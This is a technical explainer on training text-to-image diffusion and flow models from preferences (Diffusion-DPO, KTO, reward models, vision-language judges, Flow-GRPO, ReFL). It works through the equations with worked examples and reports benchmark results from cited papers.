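# Training generative models on preferences over prompts and over generated outputs

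## How an image generator is trained on preferences

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, mostly from the web, to teach it which pictures tend to go with which words. The collection contains many bad pictures and careless captions, so a generator with no further training often draws malformed hands or applies a colour to the wrong object. Preference training is a second, much shorter stage in which developers adjust the generator using judgements that one thing is better than another.

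Those judgements can compare either images or text. Usually a person, or a model used in place of one, picks the better of two generated images for a prompt, which is called output-level feedback. Text-level feedback instead compares texts for a single image, for instance by marking which of two captions describes it. Researchers developed the training methods for output-level feedback first, mostly on language models, and text-level feedback reuses them with few changes.

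### The noise-prediction loss

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models. One training step goes as follows. Take an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, pick a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (commonly 1,000), and mix the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

The fixed numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the proportions. At small $t$ the picture is nearly clean, and at $T$ almost nothing remains of it. The network receives the noisy picture, the timestep and the caption, and has to output the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that guess:

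$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, timesteps and draws of noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, using the user's prompt in place of the training caption.

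This short form of the loss comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which dropped timestep weights from the exact likelihood bound. This put less weight on nearly clean pictures and more on the difficult, noisy ones. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) then moved the whole procedure from pixels into a smaller, compressed space. They also added a text encoder, whose output the network uses at its intermediate layers through cross-attention, which lets each part of the picture draw on the relevant words. The Stable Diffusion models are based on this design.

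Many different clean images could lie beneath the same noisy one, so the best a network can do is predict the average noise given its input, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A correct caption narrows the possibilities. If the caption mentions a red ball and the image contains one, the network predicts the noise slightly more accurately. The denoising error is therefore a rough measure of how well an image and its caption match, and the preference losses below all use it.

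Flow models predict a velocity instead of noise. On the straight line $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ from an image $x_0$ to noise $x_1$, the network learns the direction $x_1 - x_0$, again under a squared error. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the velocity back. The survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) names Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image as systems with this kind of objective.

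### Reward models and reinforcement learning

The later methods are defined by comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline for language models, and the same pipeline applies to images with a change of notation.

It begins with comparisons. The generator produces two images for a prompt $c$, and an annotator chooses one. Call the preferred image $x^w$ and the other $x^l$; together they form an image pair. The next step assumes that each image has some hidden score $r(x,c)$ and that the gap between two scores governs how often people choose one image over the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

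$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x^w,c) - r(x^l,c)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero between the two scores gives even odds, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option about a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. The model also assumes a single scale, so no scores can reproduce a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

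Nobody observes the hidden scores. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number, by adjusting it until the human choices become as probable as possible under the formula. They then adjust the generator to earn high scores while staying close to a frozen copy of itself, the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,c)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

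In this objective, $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the generator in training produces image $x$ for prompt $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the reference model does. The KL divergence measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs resembling those it learned from, so a generator that moves too far from the reference model can receive unreliable scores. Without the penalty, the generator may also settle on one high-scoring output and lose its variety.

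In online training of a diffusion model, the generator has to produce new images throughout training, the reward model has to score them, and each update waits for both. According to *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026), this coupling is why online training takes so much compute and is hard to run in parallel.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can skip both the reward model and the loop. The objective above has a known best solution for any reward:

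$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the reference model and make each image more or less likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(c)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible image, so the formula is of little direct use. Solved for the reward, however, it reads

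$$r(x,c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

and Bradley-Terry asks only for the difference between two rewards under the same prompt. Both contain the same $Z(c)$, which cancels. Write the generator in training in place of $p^*$, and what remains of the reward is an implicit reward, computed from the two models alone:

$$h_\theta(x,c) = \beta\,\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid c) - \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\big]$$

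Direct preference optimization, or DPO, puts this quantity into Bradley-Terry where the hidden score stood:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(x^w,c) - h_\theta(x^l,c)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward is high when the trained generator makes an image more likely than the reference model does. The loss is an ordinary classification loss on a fixed dataset of image pairs. Training does not require a separate network to score images or the generator to produce any.

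A diffusion model cannot compute these probabilities, though. It reaches a given image by any of countless denoising paths, and $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ adds up all of them. Wallace and colleagues got round this with Diffusion-DPO, which substitutes the denoising error for the missing likelihood. Following the formulation that Wang and colleagues use, define the implicit reward of an image under a prompt as the improvement in error over the reference model:

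$$s_\theta(x,c) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

The loss is then

$$L_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\, T\, \omega_t\,\big[s_\theta(x^w,c) - s_\theta(x^l,c)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

with these symbols:

- $c$ is the prompt, and $x^w$ and $x^l$ are the preferred and the other image;
- $t$ is a random timestep, $x_t$ the noisy version of whichever image stands in the formula, and $\epsilon$ the noise in it;
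- $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the noise predictions of the trained generator and of the frozen reference model;
- $T$ is the number of timesteps, and $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on how noisy step $t$ is (a constant in practice);
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference model holds the generator back;
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from Bradley-Terry, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over image pairs, timesteps and noise.

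The difference in square brackets is the margin. As an invented example, suppose the reference model has an error of 0.1000 on both images, while the generator in training has an error of 0.0998 on the preferred image and 0.1002 on the other. The implicit rewards are +0.0002 and −0.0002, so the margin is 0.0004. With a multiplier of 2,500, the value inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31. The loss can fall by the same amount even if the generator gets worse at both images. If its errors were 0.1010 and 0.1014, the margin would still be 0.0004.

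In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the multiplier of 2,500 as typical. They treat the training update as ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred image combined with the reverse of fine-tuning on the other, both scaled by a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. With so large a multiplier, the weight acts almost like a switch that shuts off early, and developers compensate with tiny learning rates, around $10^{-8}$. Li and colleagues argue that this early shut-off suits language models, where the aim is to separate two answers, but works poorly for images, where fine detail improves through many small corrections. They replace this weight with one that changes linearly with the margin, clipped at both ends. They are arguing for their own method, but the arithmetic behind their diagnosis holds for any Diffusion-DPO run at these settings.

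The same paper derives the loss for flow models. A flow model's path from noise to image contains no randomness, so its steps have no probabilities to compare. Li and colleagues rewrite the path as an equivalent random process and arrive at the loss above, with velocity errors in place of noise errors. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, had already applied Diffusion-DPO to flow models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, so Li and colleagues seem to overstate the gap when they describe flow models as missing from earlier preference work. The 2024 paper trained small add-on matrices for 4,000 and 2,000 iterations and reported better-looking samples with better spelling in the images. The field did lack a derivation and broad testing, and most published comparisons still use the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

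The reference model can also keep a generator from learning a preferred style. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, built image pairs in which the preferred picture was a cartoon or pixel art and the rejected one was realistic. SDXL trained on these pairs with Diffusion-DPO did not learn the preferred style. The loss rewards change relative to the reference model, so a generator that starts out assigning the preferred style a very low probability can satisfy the loss while that probability stays low. Their method drops the reference model, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose its images in at least 73% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO and with plain fine-tuning. The researchers designed this test to expose the weakness. The mismatch between the reference model and the preferred images is mild on Pick-a-Pic,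 a large public set of image pairs partly made with SDXL variants.

### Single good or bad labels

Preference pairs cost money because someone has to view two images for the same prompt and choose one. A thumbs-up on a single image is far easier to collect. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such labels in *KTO*. They named it after Kahneman and Tversky, in whose prospect theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

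DPO gets its point of comparison from the second item in the pair. With one item, KTO has to find a baseline elsewhere. Write $r_\theta$ for the log-ratio $\log\,[p_\theta(x \mid c)/p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)]$. The value of an example is

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

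and training maximizes its average. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let developers correct for an excess of one label. The baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, that is, how far the model has drifted overall. A model that tries to please by making everything more likely raises $z_0$ along with $r_\theta$ and gains nothing. To estimate $z_0$ cheaply, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the output of a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and set the result to zero if it comes out negative.

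KTO matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when its labels came from splitting the same preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to images as Diffusion-KTO, again by working with individual denoising steps instead of whole-image likelihoods. It labeled images from Pick-a-Pic pairs as good if they had won at least once and bad otherwise, which gave 237,530 good examples and 690,538 bad ones. This rule is crude, since an image with one win and four losses counts as good.

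KTO and DPO treat examples that the generator gets badly wrong in opposite ways. DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that its implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. KTO's updates shrink when the implicit reward is very high or very low, so it largely ignores an example that is labelled good but that the model gives a very low probability. This helps if the label is a mistake, but as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, it also means the model never learns examples that are merely difficult.

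### Two images against two captions

All of these losses compare or label combinations of an image and a text, and a grid shows which combinations each loss uses. The captions here swap the attributes of two objects, a kind of edit used in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

| | Caption 1: "a red ball and a blue cube" | Caption 2: "a blue ball and a red cube" |
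|---|---|---|
| **Image 1** (red ball, blue cube) | match | mismatch |
| **Image 2** (blue ball, red cube) | mismatch | match |

Diffusion-DPO compares two images for one caption and trains the generator to denoise the matching image better. A caption-preference loss compares two captions for one image and trains the generator to denoise the image better when given the matching caption than when given the other one. Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, call such a loss TDPO, and Liu and colleagues call theirs TextDPO. KTO and reward models need only one caption-image pair at a time, with a label or a score.

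Ordinary preference data compares two images generated from the same prompt, and it includes no caption that the losing image would have matched. That image may have lost for reasons unrelated to the text, such as dull lighting or a strange face. When two captions are compared for the same image, a difference in beauty cannot explain the preference. Caption pairs therefore carry information about how well the text matches the image and almost none about taste.

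The derivation of DPO does not carry over directly from columns to rows either. The term $Z(c)$ cancelled because both images shared a prompt, but the prompt changes along a row, so the term no longer cancels. Xian and colleagues give a separate argument, based on the probability of a caption given an image.

Text-level feedback on a prompt rewriter does not fit in the grid because the text and the image change together. A prompt rewriter is a language model that rewords the user's request before it goes to the generator. Each wording leads to a different image, and the judge compares those images against the original request.

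### What the measures test

Papers in this field report their results on a handful of automatic measures, which fall into two groups with an awkward case between them.

| Measure | Kind | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | learned preference scorer | which image users of the Pick-a-Pic web application would choose for a prompt |
| HPSv2 | learned preference scorer | which image annotators would prefer, among images from many different generators |
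| ImageReward | learned preference scorer | how highly annotators would rank an image for its prompt |
| CLIPScore | similarity score | how close image and text lie in the internal representation of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions |
| GenEval | test of prompt-following | whether an object detector finds the requested objects in the right number, colour and position |
| T2I-CompBench | test of prompt-following | whether colours, shapes and textures belong to the right objects, and whether the objects stand in the stated relation |
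| DPG-Bench | test of prompt-following | whether the image contains the many details of a long, dense prompt |

The preference scorers are reward models used for evaluation. As Xian and colleagues note, the human choices behind such data mix image quality, fit to the prompt and personal taste, so a higher PickScore does not show which of these improved. The tests of prompt-following check specific facts about the picture and mostly do not measure whether it is attractive. CLIPScore is closer to these tests because it was trained on captions rather than preferences, but it gives a single overall similarity score and does not check specific details.

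The size of an improvement can depend heavily on how it is measured. When Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-KTO with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model it started from, Diffusion-KTO's images won 87.2% of comparisons by ImageReward but only 62.0% by HPSv2 and by CLIP. Against Diffusion-DPO, they won 78.4% by ImageReward, 53.2% by CLIP and 51.6% by HPSv2. The study's human raters also preferred Diffusion-KTO, so the improvement over Diffusion-DPO was probably real. But the win rate by CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, was close to 50%, so little of the improvement seems to have come from following the prompt more closely.

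## Scores computed on the generated image

Output-level feedback varies greatly in cost, and human judgements are the most expensive source. A reward model is cheaper to use once it has been trained on many thousands of them. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can score images without such data, though a large one needs more computation per image. Programs that check a single fact, such as the number of dogs in a picture or the spelling on a sign, are the cheapest.

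### Human comparisons and the models trained on them

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) spent two months collecting 136,892 comparisons from trained annotators. They started from 10,000 prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. Annotators rated every image for its match with the prompt, its visual fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the set. Ranking saves labour because one ranking of $k$ images gives up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, or 36 for nine images. Inspectors checked each annotation and sent the invalid ones back.

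*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a dataset collected without hired annotators, through a web application where people generate images from their own prompts and choose the ones they prefer. The second version holds 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). HPDv2, the training dataset for the HPSv2 scorer, contains 798,090 choices on 433,760 image pairs, according to *BalancedDPO* (2025). Its successor, HPDv3, covers images from newer generators. The HPSv3 scorer was trained on more than a million pairs: HPDv3 itself, samples of the three older datasets, and choices made by users of the commercial generator Midjourney.

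Xu and colleagues built the ImageReward scorer from BLIP, a model already trained on images and captions. They added a small network that turns BLIP's features into one number, and fitted the scorer to their comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. ImageReward picked the human favourite in 65.1% of held-out comparisons, against 54.8% for CLIP. Two of their annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time, so there was little room to do better on these labels.

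A reward model also learns the taste of a particular group of people judging a particular set of images. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists the accuracy of several scorers on four test sets. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, reaches 70.5% on that dataset's test pairs but 61.6% on ImageReward's. HPSv2 reaches 83.3% on HPDv2 but 63.8% on Pick-a-Pic.

Yang and colleagues built a reward model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They gave the generator a nearly clean image and its prompt, took the internal features from four layers, and trained a small network to turn these into a score. Trained on the same data as HPSv3, their model was more accurate than HPSv3 on all four test sets, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

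### Preference accuracy without visual understanding

A scorer can predict human choices fairly well but still be unable to tell whether an image matches its prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by giving each scorer one image with a correct and an incorrect caption. Guessing would be correct half the time.

| Scorer | Human image preferences (ImageReward test set) | Same objects, different arrangement (Winoground) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Count) | Average of eight caption tests |
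|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% | 66.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% | 89.4% |

The last two rows matter most, because HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on human preferences. Su and colleagues scored images with the original model by asking it whether each was a good image of the caption and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Preference training raised the model's accuracy at predicting human choices by about 10 points but lowered its visual understanding score by about 13. Su and colleagues' explanation is that the two images in a pair usually differ in style, flaws and content at once,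 so a model can often pick the winner by its appearance.

Several standard ways of preserving the original abilities were tested on a smaller vision-language model. Restricting training to small add-on matrices or to the last few layers helped only slightly, and averaging the new weights with the old ones did not help. Training the probability of "Yes" directly preserved most of the visual understanding but lowered preference accuracy by 2 points.

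Adding caption pairs worked; their labels do not depend on how good the image looks. Suppose the score is $r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$, where $a(x)$ depends on the image alone and $m(x,c)$ measures how well the caption matches it. Two captions for one image share $a(x)$, which cancels from the difference in scores, so the scorer can fit the label only through $m(x,c)$.

Su and colleagues made 37,444 such pairs from visual-reasoning datasets by swapping colours, reversing relations such as left and right, or changing a count by one. They mixed these with 119,765 image pairs from ImageReward. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model predicted 66.3% of human choices, close to HPSv3, and did much better on the caption tests. When it picked the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, GenEval accuracy was 78.1%, against 75.7% with the next-best scorer. In reinforcement learning, its average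 lead on GenEval was 5.5%. This scorer has an advantage on GenEval because the added pairs train the same skills that GenEval tests.

### Vision-language models as judges

If preference training damages a vision-language model, one alternative is to use the model without that training. *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing an image's score from the probabilities the model assigns to words. This gives a finer score than showing the model the image and the prompt and asking it for one. The paper found that asking for a score works badly for training, because the model often gives the same score to every image made from a prompt.

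The frozen model receives the generated image $x$ and a fixed request $q$, "Describe this image in detail." The original prompt $c$ then takes the place of its answer. At each position the model assigns a probability to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the image and the preceding part of the prompt. The reward is the average log-probability:

$$R(x,c) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{k=1}^{|c|}\log p(c_k \mid c_{<k}, x, q)$$

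Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, $c_k$ is the $k$-th token, and $c_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. The model generates no text, so one pass gives the reward, and the same image always gets the same reward.

In an invented prompt of ten tokens about a red ball, the model might give "red" a probability of 0.8 if the image shows a red ball and 0.1 if the ball is blue. If the other nine tokens have an average log-probability of −0.2, the rewards, which are averages over all ten tokens, are about −0.20 and −0.41. Some words are easy to guess whatever the image shows, but the prompt's log-probability without any image is the same for every image, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. Prompt length is a bigger problem, because in a prompt of 300 tokens the same wrong colour would change the average by only 0.007.

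Liu and colleagues still used long prompts. They had Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters, caption about 100,000 images in 200 to 400 words each, and used the same model and the same request to compute rewards. In each iteration, the generator produced eight images for each of 32 captions. The method needs no human labels, but training took about 100 hours on 32 GPUs for the generator Z-Image and 200 hours for QwenImage-2512.

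| Test | Z-Image, before → after | QwenImage-2512, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.75 → 0.85 | 0.56 → 0.68 |
| GenEval, colours on the right objects | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| DPG-Bench | 86.90 → 87.92 | 87.32 → 87.49 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.91 → 88.50 | 84.89 → 85.50 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.16 → 88.94 | 83.25 → 86.46 |

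TIIFBench tests how well models follow detailed instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. On 2,000 held-out captions, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the trained Z-Image in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%. The figures for QwenImage-2512 were 53.3% and 37.0%. These captions came from the same source as the training captions, so the public benchmarks are stronger evidence. The gains are clear on GenEval but very small on DPG-Bench, where QwenImage-2512 improved by 0.17 points.

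Liu and colleagues also trained Z-Image on scores that the same Qwen model gave directly. On the held-out captions, the resulting model won 28.0% of comparisons with the original, lost 31.3% and tied 40.8%, so training had apparently changed little. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge and the PromptEcho formula raised the GenEval score only to 0.77, although it gave slightly better results than the larger judge on the short TIIFBench prompts.

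The formula also worked for lettering. For an internal model that makes advertising posters, Liu and colleagues asked the judge to transcribe each poster's text and used the required wording as the answer. The share of posters with every character correct rose from 68% to 75%. They expect the reward to fail where the judge lacks visual expertise, for example in photographic aesthetics, or where judging takes several steps of reasoning.

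### Ten questions for each prompt

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each image against a list of criteria drawn from its prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini, a vision-language model, is given the prompt several times, with the aspects to consider in a different order each time, and generates criteria such as the number of objects, their positions or the wording of a sign. It then selects the ten most important. For each image, it marks every criterion as met (1) or unmet (0), and the reward is the average. An image that meets seven criteria scores 0.7, and a developer can see which three it failed.

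Feng and colleagues describe the weighting as adapted to the prompt. The formula gives every criterion a weight of one tenth, so the adaptation comes from the choice of questions. For example, a prompt with many objects may get four questions about objects and one about style.

The comparison kept the training procedure the same and changed only the reward. The GenEval score of FLUX.1 Dev, a generator with 12 billion parameters, rose from 0.812 to 0.897 with RubricRL and to 0.852 with CLIPScore, but fell to 0.802 with HPSv2. Qwen-Image scored 0.841 before training, 0.909 after training with RubricRL and 0.794 after training with HPSv2. Training on a general preference scorer such as HPSv2 can therefore make a generator worse at following prompts.

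Ten annotators checked 1,000 of the criteria. They found 98.1% consistent with the prompt and agreed with 94.8% of o4-mini's verdicts. o4-mini's errors were mostly in counting, particularly when a weak generator drew tangled bicycles or overlapping zebras, so the smallest generator in the study did not improve at counting.

A judge can also write out its reasoning before scoring, but then it has to produce text for every image in training. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in image editing by training a reward model on human preferences and 200,000 critiques written by GPT-5, then using only the model's numerical score. Using this score as the training reward raised results on an editing benchmark by 1.00 point, compared with 0.45 when GPT-4.1 was the judge. The gain was 0.82 with a reward model trained without critiques and 0.49 with one trained on critiques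 shuffled between images, so the content of the critiques mattered.

### Detectors and text readers

For some prompts a program can check the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, use an object detector to count, with the reward

$$R = 1 - \frac{|N_{\mathrm{gen}} - N_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{N_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the number of objects found and $N_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the number requested. Three dogs instead of four earn 0.75. For colour and position, the image earns part of the reward when the count is right and the rest when the colour or position is right too. For lettering, a text reader transcribes the sign, and the reward falls with the number of single-character corrections needed. "OPFN" for "OPEN" needs one correction in four characters and also earns 0.75.

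These rewards raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% and its text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. The generator had not trained on the GenEval test prompts, but the same detector supplied the training reward and scored the test. On general prompts, four separate measures of image quality and preference stayed about level or improved, which is some evidence that the generator had not just learned to raise the detector's scores.

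GenEval scores should be compared only within a paper. Su and colleagues report 61.5% for a generator after reinforcement learning, which is below the 63% that the same generator scored before training in the Flow-GRPO experiments.

### From scores to a training update

A detector's count or a model's yes-or-no verdict provides a score but no information about which pixels to change. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, trains the generator on such scores by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO applies it to flow models, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents essentially the same training loop as a general template.

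GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each denoising step, so a flow model's fixed path first has to become a random one, as it did for Diffusion-DPO. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise to every step and correct for it:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\,\epsilon$$

Time $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the image), so $\Delta t$ is negative. The predicted velocity is $v_\theta$, $\epsilon$ is new random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The expression $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the generator's estimate of the original noise. Each step removes a little more of that estimate to make up for the noise it adds, which keeps the distribution of partly finished images unchanged. Each step draws from a normal distribution centered on a predicted point, so its probability is easy to compute.

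One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Generate $G$ images for one prompt with the current generator, and store every intermediate picture. Liu and colleagues use 10 denoising steps here and 40 when the finished model is in use, because rough images are good enough for comparison.
2. Score each finished image to get rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$.
3. Turn each reward into an advantage, which is positive for an image above the group's average and negative for one below it:

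$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

4. For each stored step, compute the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ of its probability under the updated generator to its probability under the generator that produced it.
5. Adjust the weights to increase

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{GT}\sum_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

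$T$ is the number of denoising steps. Training makes all the steps that led to the image more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits each update, so with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the objective stops increasing once a step with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes drift from the reference model, and here it reduces to a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without this penalty, image quality did not drop, but the images lost their variety.

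*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every step in generating an image receives the same advantage, even if an early step places the objects correctly and a later one spoils a face. The added noise can also degrade the training images. The PromptEcho experiments avoid this noise with an update that keeps the fixed path and weights the ordinary training loss on each image by its advantage.

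The choice of scorer matters even when the update is the same. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO, once on DiT-Reward and once on HPSv3, and had GPT-5 rate the results at 18 checkpoints. Its ratings averaged 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, which was slightly below the untrained generator's 7.29. Gemini 3 Flash also rated the DiT-Reward version higher, but it rated both versions above the untrained generator. Late in training, both runs exploited their scorers, producing stiff, frontal faces and invented details.

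### Gradients through the scorer

A reward model such as ImageReward is a neural network, so one can calculate how a small change in any pixel would change its score. Reward feedback learning (ReFL), which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, passes this information back into the generator.

Tracking gradients through all 40 denoising steps would take a lot of memory, so ReFL tracks them through only one step, chosen at random between 30 and 40. It runs the earlier steps without tracking gradients. At the chosen step, the generator estimates the clean image directly, skipping any remaining steps. ReFL then scores this estimate and adjusts the generator's weights to raise the score.

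Xu and colleagues chose that range after scoring such estimates at every stage. All of them scored low before step 15, and the scorer could reliably separate good images from bad ones only after step 30. Always using the last step made training unstable. They also alternate the reward loss with the ordinary noise-prediction loss on captioned images, to keep the generator from overfitting to the scorer.

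ReFL uses the gradient of the score, which gives a direction of change for every pixel from a single image, whereas GRPO has to compare a group of images to determine which one is better. ReFL cannot use RubricRL's verdicts or a detector's count, because they provide no gradient. The PromptEcho score is differentiable in principle, but Liu and colleagues trained with group comparisons. Training on a gradient will also push the model toward any pixel change that raises the score, including changes that no person would consider an improvement.

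### Combining several scores

Developers usually want an image that matches its prompt and looks good, which means combining scores on different scales. Suppose a model generates four images for one prompt, and one scorer rates how well each image matches the prompt while another rates how good it looks. To put the scores on a common scale, developers can subtract each scorer's average over the four images from its scores and divide the results by the standard deviation of those scores.

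| Image | Alignment | Look | Raw sum | Standardized alignment | Standardized look | Sum of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 5.0 | 5.90 | 1.34 | −0.99 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 5.6 | 6.20 | −1.34 | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 5.2 | 6.00 | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.70 | 5.1 | 5.80 | −0.45 | −0.55 | −1.00 |

The raw sum ranks B first, although B matches the prompt worst. After standardization, A ranks first, narrowly ahead of C and B. The order changes because the look scores are spread about twice as widely as the alignment scores. The look scores are also higher, but that doesn't affect the order, since adding 100 to every look score would leave it unchanged.

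Standardizing the scores affects training more than it affects the ranking. If GRPO uses the raw sums, A's advantage is −0.51 and B's is 1.52, so the generator learns to avoid A, the image that best matches the prompt. With the standardized scores, A, B and C all have advantages between 0.5 and 0.65, and D has −1.73. Pareto selection, which discards an image only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, would also discard only D, since C beats it on both scores.

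Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models*, point out that GRPO's group comparison makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward. This applies to the total reward, so multiplying every reward by ten, or averaging the scores instead of adding them, leaves the advantages unchanged. But if the scores are added before normalization, the score with the widest spread dominates the sum, and normalizing the total doesn't correct this.

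*UniGen-1.5* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from a CLIP model, HPSv2 and two vision-language judges into one reward per image, then normalizes the reward within the group. Other systems, such as AR-GRPO and X-Omni, give each score a weight fixed in advance. Feng and colleagues tested the rewards from these two systems on a generator that draws images token by token. GenEval rose from 0.762 to 0.800 and 0.808, respectively, while RubricRL's plain average of ten verdicts reached 0.847. RubricRL differs in its judge as well as in how it combines scores, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

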